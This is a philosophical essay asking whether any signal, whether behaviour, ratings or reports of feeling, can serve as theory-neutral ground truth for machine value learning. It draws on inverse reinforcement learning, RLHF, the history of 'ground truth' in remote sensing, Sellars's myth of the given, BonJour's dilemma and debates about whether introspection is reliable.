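# Is there a theory-neutral ground truth for learning human values?

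## What "ground truth" means in value learning

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from data about them, so that a machine can act on it. The data are things people do or say, such as the route someone drives to work, the stars they give a restaurant, or a remark that a conversation upset them. A *signal* is any such data that a learning system treats as evidence of value. Value learning is needed because most of what people want from machines is hard to write down. Chess is an exception, since a program can count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. But Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention scrambling an egg as a task for which the right scoring rule is unclear, and a rule for "give this person good advice" is much harder to write.

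People often describe value learning as fitting a model to *ground truth*, meaning data they treat as correct and use to train the model or score its outputs. What a person does or says may not qualify, because it may not be *theory-neutral*. A signal is theory-neutral if it can count as evidence of value without a prior assumption about what it is evidence of.

### Learning from behaviour and from judgements

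Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The behaviour must be at least roughly optimal because we can infer what people want from what they do only if they act so as to get it. With that assumption, the method can work at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the overall quality of recommended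 routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

But even perfect data on behaviour don't determine the reward function. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. Rawat and Rust give another example, which scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly, but it amounts to the theory that people value doing whatever they do. Similarly, adding a bonus to a driver's true reward function for arriving at each junction, and subtracting the same amount for leaving it, doesn't change which routes are best. But if the roads change, the best routes under the two reward functions can differ, and much of the reason for wanting a reward function is to get advice about new situations.

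One common fix is to assume the reward for one action in each situation and infer the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice gives wrong rewards even though the model still fits the behaviour exactly. This is an *interpretive assumption*, a claim about how the signal relates to value that is not contained in the signal itself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people for judgements instead of watching them act. In outline, people first judge a model's outputs, typically by saying which of two replies they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018)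 sets out the general scheme and states its assumptions. A system must be able to learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and for many tasks it must be easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. For example, many people who cannot cook can tell a burnt omelette from a good one. The paper leaves the question of whose preferences to learn outside its scope.

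A reward model predicts judgements. Saying that it has learned someone's values assumes that the judgements express those values, and how much this assumption matters depends on what the system is for. A system meant to imitate a person can copy her mistakes and still do its job. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a harder aim, which is to learn a utility function (a scoring rule that may take whole histories as input) that captures what people care about, so that a machine could do better for them than they would do for themselves. Such a machine has to distinguish what people want from what they get wrong, and in the discussion under the essay Shah grants that this takes a good model of human mistakes. One commenter there doubts that looking inside the brain would solve the problem, because somebody would still have to say how to interpret what they found.

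### From aerial photographs to labels

The technical sense of "ground truth" seems to come from military reconnaissance. In *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) reports finding it in papers from January and February 1964 in the CIA's online archive. An aircraft had flown over a target with a sensor, and ground truth was the record of what was actually there. One paper includes hourly weather reports, airport logs and flash photographs of the target in that record. Within a year or so the phrase had reached civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Students usually meet it through crop mapping, where a satellite image shows a field as a patch of a certain colour and someone walks out to see whether it is wheat. Woodhouse wants to retire the term but nearly accepts it in this case, because the field either is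 or isn't wheat and a person standing in it has the best available measurement.

Doubts about the word "truth" came early. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, thought "surface observations" a more logical name, partly because people on the ground make errors too. In the fieldwork behind that paper, on farms near Purdue University in Indiana, researchers could see or measure row width and insect damage themselves, but they could learn the seed variety, planting date and fertiliser only from the farmer or agronomist in charge. So part of the "ground truth" was testimony, and anyone who used it had to assume that the farmer remembered correctly and answered honestly.

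An accurate measurement can also measure the wrong thing. Woodhouse describes a comparison of two ways of measuring albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, across Greenland. Weather stations on the ice measure it over at most about 350 square metres, while one pixel of the satellite product covers about 214,000. Researchers had often blamed the satellite when the two disagreed, because they treated the stations as "ground truth". A drone survey showed that the stations were overestimating the albedo of the wider area by up to 10 per cent, because the patch under the instrument was not typical of its surroundings. The instruments worked correctly, but they measured a smaller area than a climate modeller would need. Similarly, a sincere rating could measure something slightly different from what a researcher wants to know.

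Machine learning borrowed the phrase for labelled data. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual meaning, which is the assumed correct labels that developers use to train and evaluate models. Often there is no physical site where the labels can be checked. A person looks at an image or a sentence and writes down a label, which is then treated as the ground truth. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) collects cases in which the data no longer show that somebody made a decision. A well-known dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its compilers classed those of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is sensible for foragers, but the dataset no longer records which mushrooms are known to be poisonous. In another case, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74 per cent accuracy. When they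 relabelled the same pixels with 5 coarser types, they got 92 per cent. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for.

Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction and not an objective truth. Their cases show that people's choices shape the labels, but not that the labels describe nothing real, since whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on how people label it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) more usefully distinguishes ground truth from the labels researchers have. It defines ground truth as the true value of whatever annotators are trying to measure, which may be unknown or disputed, and allows that a single true value may not exist. If ground truth were available for every item, the paper notes, nobody would need annotators. Researchers instead use proxies such as "gold labels", which often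 come from experts, and "silver labels", which combine several annotators' answers, for instance by majority vote.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls a set of human judgements "ground truth" about values may mean that there is a fact about what these people value, that some signal reveals this fact without interpretation, or only that some signal is good enough to use as a standard. People checking whether a satellite has correctly identified a wheat field hardly ever need to distinguish these claims. The field has a crop in it, looking at the�crop seems to be enough to identify it, and that observation is a good standard for scoring the satellite. With values, one of these claims can be true while another is false, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

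Calling something "ground truth" can be a modest claim that it is a good enough standard for a limited purpose. In statistics and machine learning, people call such a proxy a *gold standard* and judge other estimates against it. Woodhouse thinks that "ground truth" in remote sensing was only ever a colloquial name for what measurement specialists call the accepted reference value. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) similarly describes the traditional meaning as the best available information. Neither definition requires the standard to be correct. A company that wants to know which style of reply brings customers back can reasonably use customers' choices as its standard without having any view about what they value. The danger is forgetting the limited purpose. According to *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), people in remote sensing usually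 assume without saying so that the reference data are perfect, but they rarely are, and their errors can make a classifier look much better or worse than it is.

Whether there is a fact about what a person values is a separate dispute. Under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah takes up the objection that people contradict themselves too much to have a "true utility function". Shah replies that if all the courses of action open to someone can be ranked from worst to best, then some utility function makes the top one optimal, and that function is the one to look for. A commenter answers that the ranking would involve many difficult judgement calls, and that people would always be nervous about making a mistake "by the light of a standard that we cannot properly describe". The exchange leaves the dispute unresolved, but it doesn't need to be resolved for present purposes.

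The claim at issue is that some signal reveals a person's values without interpretation. Someone can reject this claim and still firmly believe that there is a fact to find. For example, the date a farmer sowed a field is a fact, but the field doesn't show it, and the farmer's word is evidence of it only given some trust in the farmer. Someone who rejects the claim can also keep using ratings as a gold standard, provided they can say what the ratings are good enough for.

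### The student and the two replies

In an invented example, a student who has failed an exam reads two replies to her account of it, one gentle and one blunt about what went wrong. She chooses the gentle reply, but the next day she rates the blunt one 8 and the gentle one 6. She also reports that she felt worse while reading the blunt one.

Which of these is treated as the ground truth about what she values depends on the method or theory of value. Inverse reinforcement learning would use the choice. RLHF could use the choice or the rating, depending on which the developers collected. Someone who thinks that what matters in a life is how it feels from the inside would use the report. All three signals may be accurate: she did pick the gentle reply, she does think better of the blunt one a day later, and it did hurt to read. They conflict only when someone takes each of them to show which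 reply was better by her own values, and that interpretation is not contained in any of the signals.

Someone could ask her which of her answers to go by, but her reply would be a fourth signal, and she might give it in the mood of the first day or of the second. They could also wait for the resit. If she follows the blunt advice and passes, that seems to favor the blunt reply, provided that passing mattered more to her that evening than a few hours of not feeling stupid. Trusting the rating because she had time to think is reasonable, but it makes the interpretive assumption that reflection brings people closer to their values, whereas somebody else might say that it brings them closer to what they think they ought to value.

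Each proposed tie-breaker needs a reason for trusting it, and that reason needs another. This is the *regress argument*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates with a palm reader who predicts that a man will die soon because the lifeline on his hand is short. To be justified, the palm reader needs good reason to believe both that the line is short and that short lines make early death probable. Those reasons are also beliefs, so they need support, as do the beliefs that support them. If every belief must be supported by inference from another, the chain either circles back to its start or never ends, and no finite person can complete an endless chain of reasoning. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all others rest on them. Coherentists hold that beliefs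 are justified by how they fit together rather than along a chain, and that none of them forms a privileged base.

The step from the student's 8 to her values needs support, as does the palm reader's inference from Fred's short line. Nobody doubts that she wrote down an 8 or that the line is short. Some philosophers think it too strict to demand a justified belief about that step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. On their view, good evidence can justify a person's belief even if the person has no justified belief that the evidence is good. That may well be right about ordinary believers, but it helps a developer less, because a developer has to pick a rule for getting from numbers to values and so takes a position on the step. A foundationalist might hope to find one signal for which the step needs no defence. The student's report of how she felt looks like the best candidate,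 since beliefs such as "I have a headache" are standard examples of beliefs that rest on no others. However, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that no evidence is simply given in this way, including reports of experience.

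## Sellars's argument that no evidence is simply given

Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) first gave the argument in three lectures at the University of London in March 1956 and published it that year as *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He grants at the outset that seeing something differs from inferring it. Someone who sees that a traffic light is green doesn't work this out from premises. Sellars thinks the existence of "the given" would be uncontroversial if the term meant only what people observe in this way.

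The target is a stronger idea, which Sellars calls the *myth of the given*. The definition comes late in the essay, in a part that an anthology reprints as Sellars's *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (1956). In one of its forms, the myth is that there must be particular facts that meet two conditions:

- (a) A person can know each of these facts without inference, and knowing it presupposes no other knowledge, whether of particular facts or of general truths.
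- (b) Knowledge of these facts is the final court of appeal for all other factual claims about the world.

The second half of (a) matters most. Sellars holds that a piece of knowledge can presuppose other knowledge without being inferred from it. The person at the traffic light infers nothing, but she may still need to know a good deal about colours, and about looking at things, before her glance counts as knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, the argument doesn't depend on how certain the foundation is. Sellars did think that any belief could turn out to be wrong, but his objection applies equally to a foundation that is only probable.

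### Sensing and knowing

Sellars begins with sense-datum theories, which were the best-known version of the idea. A sense datum is whatever a person is directly aware of in experience, such as the red patch in her visual field when she looks at a tomato. She might be wrong about the tomato, which could be wax or a hallucination, but it seems that she can hardly be wrong about the patch. According to Sellars, the classical theories are committed to three claims:

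- A. If someone senses a red patch, she knows without inference that it is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- C. People have to learn how to know that something is red, or that it is any other kind of thing.

If any two of these claims are true, the third is false. A newborn baby feels pain and sees colours without being taught, which illustrates B. If A is also true, sensing a colour amounts to knowing what colour it is, so the baby has knowledge it never had to learn, and C is false.

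A theorist therefore has to drop one of the three claims, and Sellars describes the consequences of each choice. Without A, sensing may still be necessary for knowledge, but it isn't itself knowledge. Without B, sense data no longer have much to do with the itches, tickles and afterimages they were supposed to be. Without C, people can classify things without having learned to, which most empiricists don't want to accept. This last consequence is a problem only for empiricists, and a philosopher who thinks people are born with some concepts might happily accept it. So the triad is a problem for one family of theories but doesn't refute every kind of foundation.

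Sellars's diagnosis of why the theories were attractive applies more generally. Sensations look like ideal evidence because people can misperceive a tomato, but it makes no sense to call a sensation mistaken. Sellars replies that it then makes no sense to call a sensation correct either. An itch is never wrong because having an itch isn't claiming anything. The belief "I have an itch on my left arm" can be true or false, but it applies concepts that the person had to learn.

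### The necktie shop

A defender of the given could replace "this is green" with "this looks green to me", which seems safer and more basic. Sellars answers with a story about John, who works in a necktie shop. John has learned the colour words in the usual way, but he has only ever seen things in normal light. When electric lighting is invented, he installs it after all his neighbours have. One of them, Jim, comes in for a tie, and John offers him a green one. Jim says it isn't green and takes John outside, where the tie is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties and daylight changes it back. Jim says that would be a strange kind of change, and John has to agree.

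The next time someone asks about that tie, John stifles the impulse to say "green" and says "blue". He infers that it is blue from what happened last time; he doesn't see that it is. He learns only later to say that the tie looks green, but that the customer should take it outside and see.

Sellars thinks that when John learns to say how a tie looks, he is learning to withhold endorsement from a claim about the tie, rather than discovering a more modest sort of fact that was there all along underneath the facts about ties. Someone who says "I see that the tie is green" describes an experience as involving the claim that the tie is green, and endorses that claim. Saying "the tie looks green" describes the same kind of experience without endorsing the claim.

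This account has the advantage of explaining how a tie can look red to someone without looking scarlet, crimson or any other particular shade. That would be puzzling if looking red were an ordinary fact about objects, since anything that is red is some shade of red. But if a look involves a claim, it need not specify a shade, because claims can be vague. People can believe, for example, that Cleopatra's Needle is tall without believing that it is any particular number of feet tall.

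If Sellars is right, John can't understand "looks green" unless he already understands "is green", because saying "looks green" is a cautious way of using "is green". And to understand "is green", he needs to know something about the circumstances in which people can tell a thing's colour by looking at it. Sellars accepts that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to standard observers in standard conditions. He thinks this is true because "standard conditions" means the conditions in which things look the way they are, so it doesn't define being red in terms of something simpler. Falling back on claims about how things look therefore doesn't give us a fact that a person could know without knowing anything else.

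### What makes an observation report credible

The necktie story is about which concepts a person needs, and it doesn't explain what justifies an observation. Sellars addresses this later in the essay with roughly the following argument.

1. A statement expresses knowledge only if it is credible, and only if the way the speaker comes to make it has something to do with its credibility. A lucky guess may express a firm conviction, but it doesn't express knowledge.
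2. "This is green" doesn't get its credibility by inference from other statements. It also differs from "2 + 2 = 4", which is credible whenever anyone says it. "This is green" is credible because of the circumstances in which someone says it.
3. The report must therefore be a reliable sign. Speakers of English tend to say "this is green" when they are looking at a green thing in standard conditions, and not otherwise, so a listener can infer from the report that something green is there.
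4. Reliability isn't enough, because the speaker must also recognise the report's authority. Sellars calls this the decisive hurdle.
5. To recognise it, the speaker must know that reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions.
6. That is general knowledge, so nobody can know by observation that this thing is green without knowing many other things as well.

The traditional alternative to step 3 is that the words express an inner awareness that justifies itself. Sellars regards this idea as central to the myth, and compares such awareness to the tortoise that holds up the elephant that holds up the world. Empiricists traditionally thought that people first observe particular facts and later generalise from them, but Sellars argues that even the first observation that counts as knowledge depends on a generalisation.

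Sellars's account seems to lead to a regress. If observing something now requires knowing that one's reports are reliable, and people learn that from earlier observations, then those observations required the same knowledge, and so on. Sellars replies that this objection misunderstands what it means to say that someone knows something. To say that Jones knows something is to say that he can justify it, not to describe an event inside him. The account requires only that Jones now knows his reports are reliable and can cite past occasions as evidence. He has to remember that the things he called green on those occasions were green, but he needn't have known it then. A small child who says "green" at the right moments has a useful habit but may have no knowledge. Years later, when she understands what she was doing, she can use those episodes as evidence.

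This stops the regress, but in a way some philosophers won't accept. Jones's memories support his trust in his reports, but he has to trust those memories too. Sellars accepts this mutual support. He thinks general claims and observations rest on each other in different respects, and that the word "foundation" hides the way observations rest on general claims. He still regards empirical knowledge as real knowledge, and science as rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, reads the essay as an attack on traditional empiricism only. On this reading, experience can still give people knowledge, but that knowledge always presupposes other knowledge.

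Step 4 is the weakest point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* describes the philosopher William Alston's distinction between being justified and showing that one is. A grandmother who looks at her hands is justified in believing that she has hands, even if she can't defend the reliability of her eyesight. Howard-Snyder (2012), in *Foundationalism*, adds that young children have many justified beliefs that they can't argue for.

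Howard-Snyder also grants that nobody can believe that something is green without having many other beliefs, since having the concept requires them. But it doesn't follow that those other beliefs justify this one. Similarly, nobody could exist if two and two didn't make four, but nobody exists because of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of Sellars's argument explicitly assumes the step that Howard-Snyder would reject, that if one piece of knowledge presupposes another, the first depends on the second for its justification. The entry also notes that Sellars argues case by case. No list of candidates for the given could be complete, so his argument seriously challenges foundationalism but doesn't conclusively refute it.

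### The Sellarsian dilemma

In *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, Laurence BonJour (1978) turned the challenge into a shorter argument that doesn't depend on a list of candidates. He starts from the idea that a justified belief is one that the believer has good reason to think true. Suppose a foundationalist says that some beliefs are basic because they have a certain feature, such as being about the believer's own sensations. Then the believer needs reason to think both that her belief has this feature and that beliefs with this feature are usually true. At least one of those reasons will be a further empirical belief, so the original belief isn't basic.

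The traditional way out is to say that the reason isn't a belief. It is a direct awareness of the fact itself, which some philosophers call intuition or immediate apprehension. The *Sellarsian dilemma* is BonJour's argument against this move. It can be set out as follows:

1. A belief is justified only if the person who holds it has access to a reason to think it true.
2. If the belief rests on no other beliefs, that reason must be a direct awareness of something.
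3. A direct awareness either applies concepts to its object, and so makes a claim about it, or does not.
4. If it applies concepts, the claim might be false, so the awareness needs justification itself.
5. If it doesn't apply concepts, it makes no claim, so it can't give anyone a reason to think that a belief is true.
6. Therefore no belief is justified without support from something that itself needs justification.

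The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates premise 5 with the smell of a field of flowers. To someone who hasn't learned to associate the smell with flowers, it doesn't represent the world as being one way or another, so it is hard to see what belief it could support. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a good illustration of premise 4, because the experience represents two lines as unequal when they are the same length.

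BonJour thinks foundationalists cannot find a state that is enough like a belief to justify other beliefs but doesn't need justification itself. A state can support a belief only because it presents something as true, and that also opens it to doubt. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes a later version of the argument that extends it to any representational state, however primitive, because someone can always ask whether the state represents the world accurately.

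### Replies to the dilemma

Richard Fumerton denies premise 5, that awareness without concepts can't justify. He appeals to *acquaintance*, a direct awareness that involves no judgement, like a person's awareness of her own headache. Fumerton grants that acquaintance with the headache alone justifies nothing. But he argues that she is justified in believing she has a headache if she also has the thought "I have a headache" and is acquainted with the thought, the headache, and the match between them, because she is then directly aware of everything that makes the thought true. None of these acts of awareness involves judgement, so none needs justification itself.

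Hasan (2013), in *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma*, explains why justification requires acquaintance with the match between a thought and a fact. Someone whose visual field is crowded with shapes may correctly believe that it contains a red pentagon, but without being justified, because she hasn't noticed that her belief matches the fact. Hasan thinks Fumerton's reply succeeds, but admits that many people doubt they have ever been acquainted with such a match. Hasan answers that checking whether one has this kind of awareness is much harder than having it. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, and the beliefs the theory most clearly supports are about the believer's own present experience.

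BonJour later abandoned coherentism for a similar view, on which every conscious experience includes an awareness of its own content. A belief about the experience is justified only if the person also recognises that it fits the experience. Hasan objects that recognising a fit is itself a judgement, so premise 4 applies to it. If that judgement needs no further support, it isn't clear why the original belief needed any. So BonJour's later reply, which rejects premise 5, also needs an exception to premise 4.

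Timothy McGrew also rejects premise 5, but avoids any judgement of fit by making the experience part of the belief. Someone in pain can attend to the pain and think "I am experiencing this", where "this" refers to the pain itself. She can't form the belief without having the experience, so the belief can't be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that such beliefs contain too little information. "I am experiencing this" doesn't specify the kind of experience, and if she adds that it is a pain, or a bad one, she is classifying it and could be wrong.

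Michael Huemer and James Pryor reject premise 4, that an awareness with a claim as its content needs justification. They hold that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has reason for doubt. A seeming isn't a belief, since the Müller-Lyer lines still seem unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal. People can't hold a seeming responsibly or irresponsibly, so it may make no sense to ask for its justification. This view allows many more foundations than acquaintance does. The encyclopedia's examples of things that may seem true include "there is a cat on my lap" and "pleasure is good", so some foundations could be about value.

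The usual objection is that this makes justification too easy to get. Hasan points out that a table may seem red because it is red or because it is a white table under a red lamp, and that the seeming alone doesn't favour either explanation. Another case from the literature is more worrying for anyone interested in values. Jill is afraid that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes him look angry to her. On Huemer's principle, his looking angry still gives her some justification for believing that he is. Some defenders accept this result and say that Jill's problem is something other than a lack of justification.

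*Reliabilism*, whose best-known defender is Alvin Goldman, denies premise 1, that the believer needs access to a reason. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, provided the believer has no good reason to distrust that process. The process may start from sensory stimulation rather than from other beliefs, so the regress stops. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable, or even have thought about it.

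BonJour objects that such a person is a kind of "cognitive thermometer". An observer who knows that her beliefs are reliable can learn about the world from her, as people learn the temperature from a thermometer, but from her own point of view it is an accident that she is right. Zalabardo answers in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that this objection relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. BonJour's original requirement that every justifying feature be supported by a further justified belief also appears too strong, because no theory could meet it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even coherence among beliefs would fail to meet it, since the believer would need reason to think that her beliefs cohere and that coherent beliefs tend to be true.

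So the dilemma shows what a foundationalist has to defend, but not that foundationalism is false. Each reply has serious defenders.

### The dilemma for signals of value

The argument applies more easily to value learning than to ordinary knowledge. Take the student who chose the gentle reply but rated the blunt one higher the next day. Suppose a developer also recorded her pulse, and that it jumped when she opened the blunt reply. The dilemma for a developer who wants to learn her values from such signals is this:

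1. A signal is evidence of value without interpretation only if it supports, with no further assumption, some claim about what is good for her or what she values.
2. A signal is either a bare event or the expression of a judgement.
3. A bare event says nothing about value, so the developer needs an assumption that connects it to value.
4. A judgement of value does say something about value, but it can be mistaken, so the developer needs a reason to trust judgements of that kind.
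5. Therefore no signal is evidence of value without interpretation.

The jump in her pulse is a bare event that could come from shame, anger, sudden hope, or having just run upstairs. Even if the developer knew the cause was shame, that wouldn't settle whether the blunt reply was bad for her. If she says "the blunt reply was better for me", she makes the sort of claim the developer wants. But people are sometimes wrong about what was better for them, and she may be trying to sound tough.

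Her rating of 8 doesn't avoid both problems, even though it is a recorded number and is also about how good the reply was. The number is only an event in a database until somebody says what the scale measured. If it measured how good she thought the reply was for her, the rating expresses a judgement, which might be wrong. If it measured how polite the reply was, the rating isn't about her values. Her report that reading the reply hurt is also a judgement, about an experience, and the developer needs a further claim to conclude from it that the reply was bad for her.

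The foundationalist replies help the developer less than they help the believer, because they are about what justifies a person in her own beliefs. If Fumerton is right, the student's acquaintance with her own distress justifies her belief that she was distressed. But the developer isn't acquainted with her distress. He has a sentence she typed, and needs to assume that she was sincere and meant by "hurt" what other people mean by it. McGrew's "I am experiencing this" is even less useful to someone else, because a reader can't tell what "this" refers to.

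Huemer's view has a similar limit. If it seems to the student that the blunt reply was better, that may give her some justification for believing it. If it also seems that way to the developer reading her messages, the developer could have some justification too, but it would come from the developer's own impression about value and not from the student's signals alone. To rely on the student's impression, the developer needs a reason to think that her impressions about such things are trustworthy.

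Someone can therefore think Sellars and BonJour were wrong about ordinary knowledge and still accept the dilemma for signals. The dilemma assumes only that a developer who infers values from somebody else's behaviour needs a premise about how the two are related, not that all evidence needs support from other beliefs. Of the replies, only reliabilism seems to avoid this requirement, because on that view a process can be good enough even if nobody has defended a premise about it.

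### Whether a reliable correlation is enough

The objection is that a machine doesn't need to justify anything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without knowing that its sensor is accurate. If people give higher ratings to replies that are better for them, a system trained on those ratings will tend to give good replies, whether or not it can justify relying on them. On Goldman's view, the system's beliefs, if it has any, might even be justified.

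Much of this objection is right. Whether the system does people good depends on whether ratings correlate with value, not on whether anyone can prove it, and if that correlation is strong enough, calling the ratings "given" adds nothing. But the objection doesn't quite address the claim that a signal can count as evidence of value before anyone has interpreted it. The ratings alone don't show that they correlate reliably with value, so a developer who calls them reliable is making an interpretive assumption, which may be true.

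The developer also differs from the machine in having to know which signal is reliable. In BonJour's comparison, the person reading a thermometer has to know that it works, though the thermometer itself knows nothing. The advice to use whichever signal is reliable is correct, but it doesn't help anyone find that signal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy varies its palm-reader example by supposing that short lifelines really do go with short lives, though the palm reader has no reason to think so. The prediction would then be a good one, but intuitively the palm reader still wouldn't be justified in making it. A reliabilist may disagree. Either way, we could test the link by recording the lines on a few thousand palms and how long each person lives, since whether someone has died doesn't depend on any theory about palms.

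It is hard to say what could serve the purpose of the death records when the subject is values. The developer could compare the student's ratings with what she says a year later or with a wise friend's opinion, but these are also signals of value. Each comparison shows only whether two signals agree. To learn whether the ratings are right, the developer has to assume something about how often the other signal is right.

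Students could mostly agree with their earlier verdicts whether those verdicts were mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose, as a made-up example, that they judge which of two replies is better for them in 100 cases, each with a correct answer, and give the same verdict in 90 of them a year later. In the other 10, exactly one of the two verdicts is correct. If 80 of the later verdicts are correct, between 70 and 90 of the original ones are too. But if only 30 of the later verdicts are correct, perhaps because the students have spent the year convincing themselves that suffering was good for them, between 20 and 40 of the original ones are correct.

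John's neighbour had a similar problem with the tie and solved it by taking it outside. This worked because both men already knew that neckties don't change colour when taken outside, and because everyone in town agreed that colours should be judged in daylight. The student's case lacks both advantages. She may have wanted comfort on the first evening and advice on the second, so both signals could be right. There is also no agreed equivalent of daylight, because whether a calm judgement about grief or love is better than an upset one is partly a question about what matters.

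A developer can still test a signal on cases that hardly anyone disputes. If a method for reading values from behaviour implied that people like being scalded, because they keep getting into showers that turn out to be too hot, the developer would be right to reject it. But whether a method passes or fails this test, the developer is relying on the value judgement that being scalded is bad for people. That judgement is about as safe as value judgements get, but it comes from the developer's general knowledge of people, not from the record of who got into which shower. A method that passes may still be wrong about the student's two replies, since the test used only cases where the answer was already obvious.

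## Reports of experience as evidence of value

People learn that being scalded is bad by being scalded, apparently without needing a theory. If any signal can count as evidence of value without interpretation, a report of pain or pleasure is the best candidate, because the badness of pain seems to be part of how it feels. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu builds on this idea in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* to argue that pleasure is the only thing people can know to be good.

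### Sinhababu's argument

By "pleasure" Sinhababu means any experience of feeling good, from getting a massage to seeing a friend succeed. Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* gives a shorter version of the case, and together the two papers make roughly this argument:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so error about morality is widespread.
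3. Where error about a topic is widespread, people should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. Phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward at an experience to find out what it is like, is reliable.
5. Phenomenal introspection tells people that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad.
6. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable on its own.
7. Therefore people should give up all their moral beliefs except the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it.

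To support premise 2, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem still ends happily. Sinhababu defends premise 3 by induction. Someone who has never seen her own appendix expects to have one because other people do, and she should likewise expect her moral beliefs to contain errors because other people's do.

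Premise 5 relies on a comparison with colour. Someone attending to her experience of lemon yellow can tell that it is bright, and when she attends to pleasure, she can tell that it is good. Sinhababu thinks people should trust introspection about goodness because it is reliable about other features of experience. Galileo similarly trusted his telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it worked on distant things on Earth.

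If the argument is sound, a developer still has to trust that people report their feelings honestly. But the developer wouldn't have to supply the link between feeling and value, because each person would observe it for herself.

Some philosophers would reject premise 1, because they think moral judgements express attitudes or depend on a standpoint, so that two people can disagree without either being wrong. Sinhababu assumes that these views are mistaken. Others would say that most moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Sinhababu replies that the factual beliefs are often rationalisations, as when people committed to men's authority over women easily come to believe that women are less rational.

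People also disagree about whether pleasure is always good, since some think that sexual pleasure is bad. Sinhababu attributes their view to guilt or disgust, which are unreliable, rather than to introspection. He may well be right, but he gives no independent test of which process produced a particular judgement. Without one, defenders of almost any moral intuition could attribute the opposite intuition to an unreliable process.

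### Whether introspection is reliable

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) denies premise 4, arguing that people make large mistakes about their current experience even when they reflect on it calmly. For example, most people he asks say they see a wide area of their desk clearly at any one moment. But the eye picks up fine detail only within about one or two degrees of the centre of vision, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side has to bring it very close to the centre before she can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that this test measures eyesight, not experience. But after practising attending to the edges of their vision, most of the people he has spoken to conclude that their experience was never as clear as they had thought.

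In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar in Santa Cruz spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and emotions. At the end, 17 said it does and 8 said it doesn't, though all of them could examine their own thinking at any time. Unless people's minds differ enormously, some of these experts were wrong about a basic feature of their own experience.

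Emotions are closer to what a developer wants to know about. Schwitzgebel's wife sometimes tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for the anger, doesn't find it, and is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He also suspects that most people are poor judges of whether they really enjoy things such as Christmas.

Sinhababu replies that even Schwitzgebel admits people can tell whether they are in serious pain. Schwitzgebel agrees that it is hard to go badly wrong about vivid pains, but he thinks generalising from them "rigs the game". People confuse mild pains with itches, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. Both could be right. Sinhababu needs introspection to be reliable only about whether an experience feels good or bad, and it probably is when the feeling is strong. But most signals a developer collects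 are about mild feelings, such as whether a reply was slightly annoying.

*On the Unreliability of Introspection* offers another defence, which accepts that people are often wrong about their experiences. In its example, someone threatens you with a red-hot poker but touches your neck with an ice cube, and you believe that you feel burning heat. The paper argues that your experience of cold still gives you justification to believe that you feel cold, but you fail to use it. On this view, introspection can have a special status even though people are bad at it. That may support a theory of justification, but the developer still receives only your mistaken report that your neck is burning.

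### From feeling good to being good

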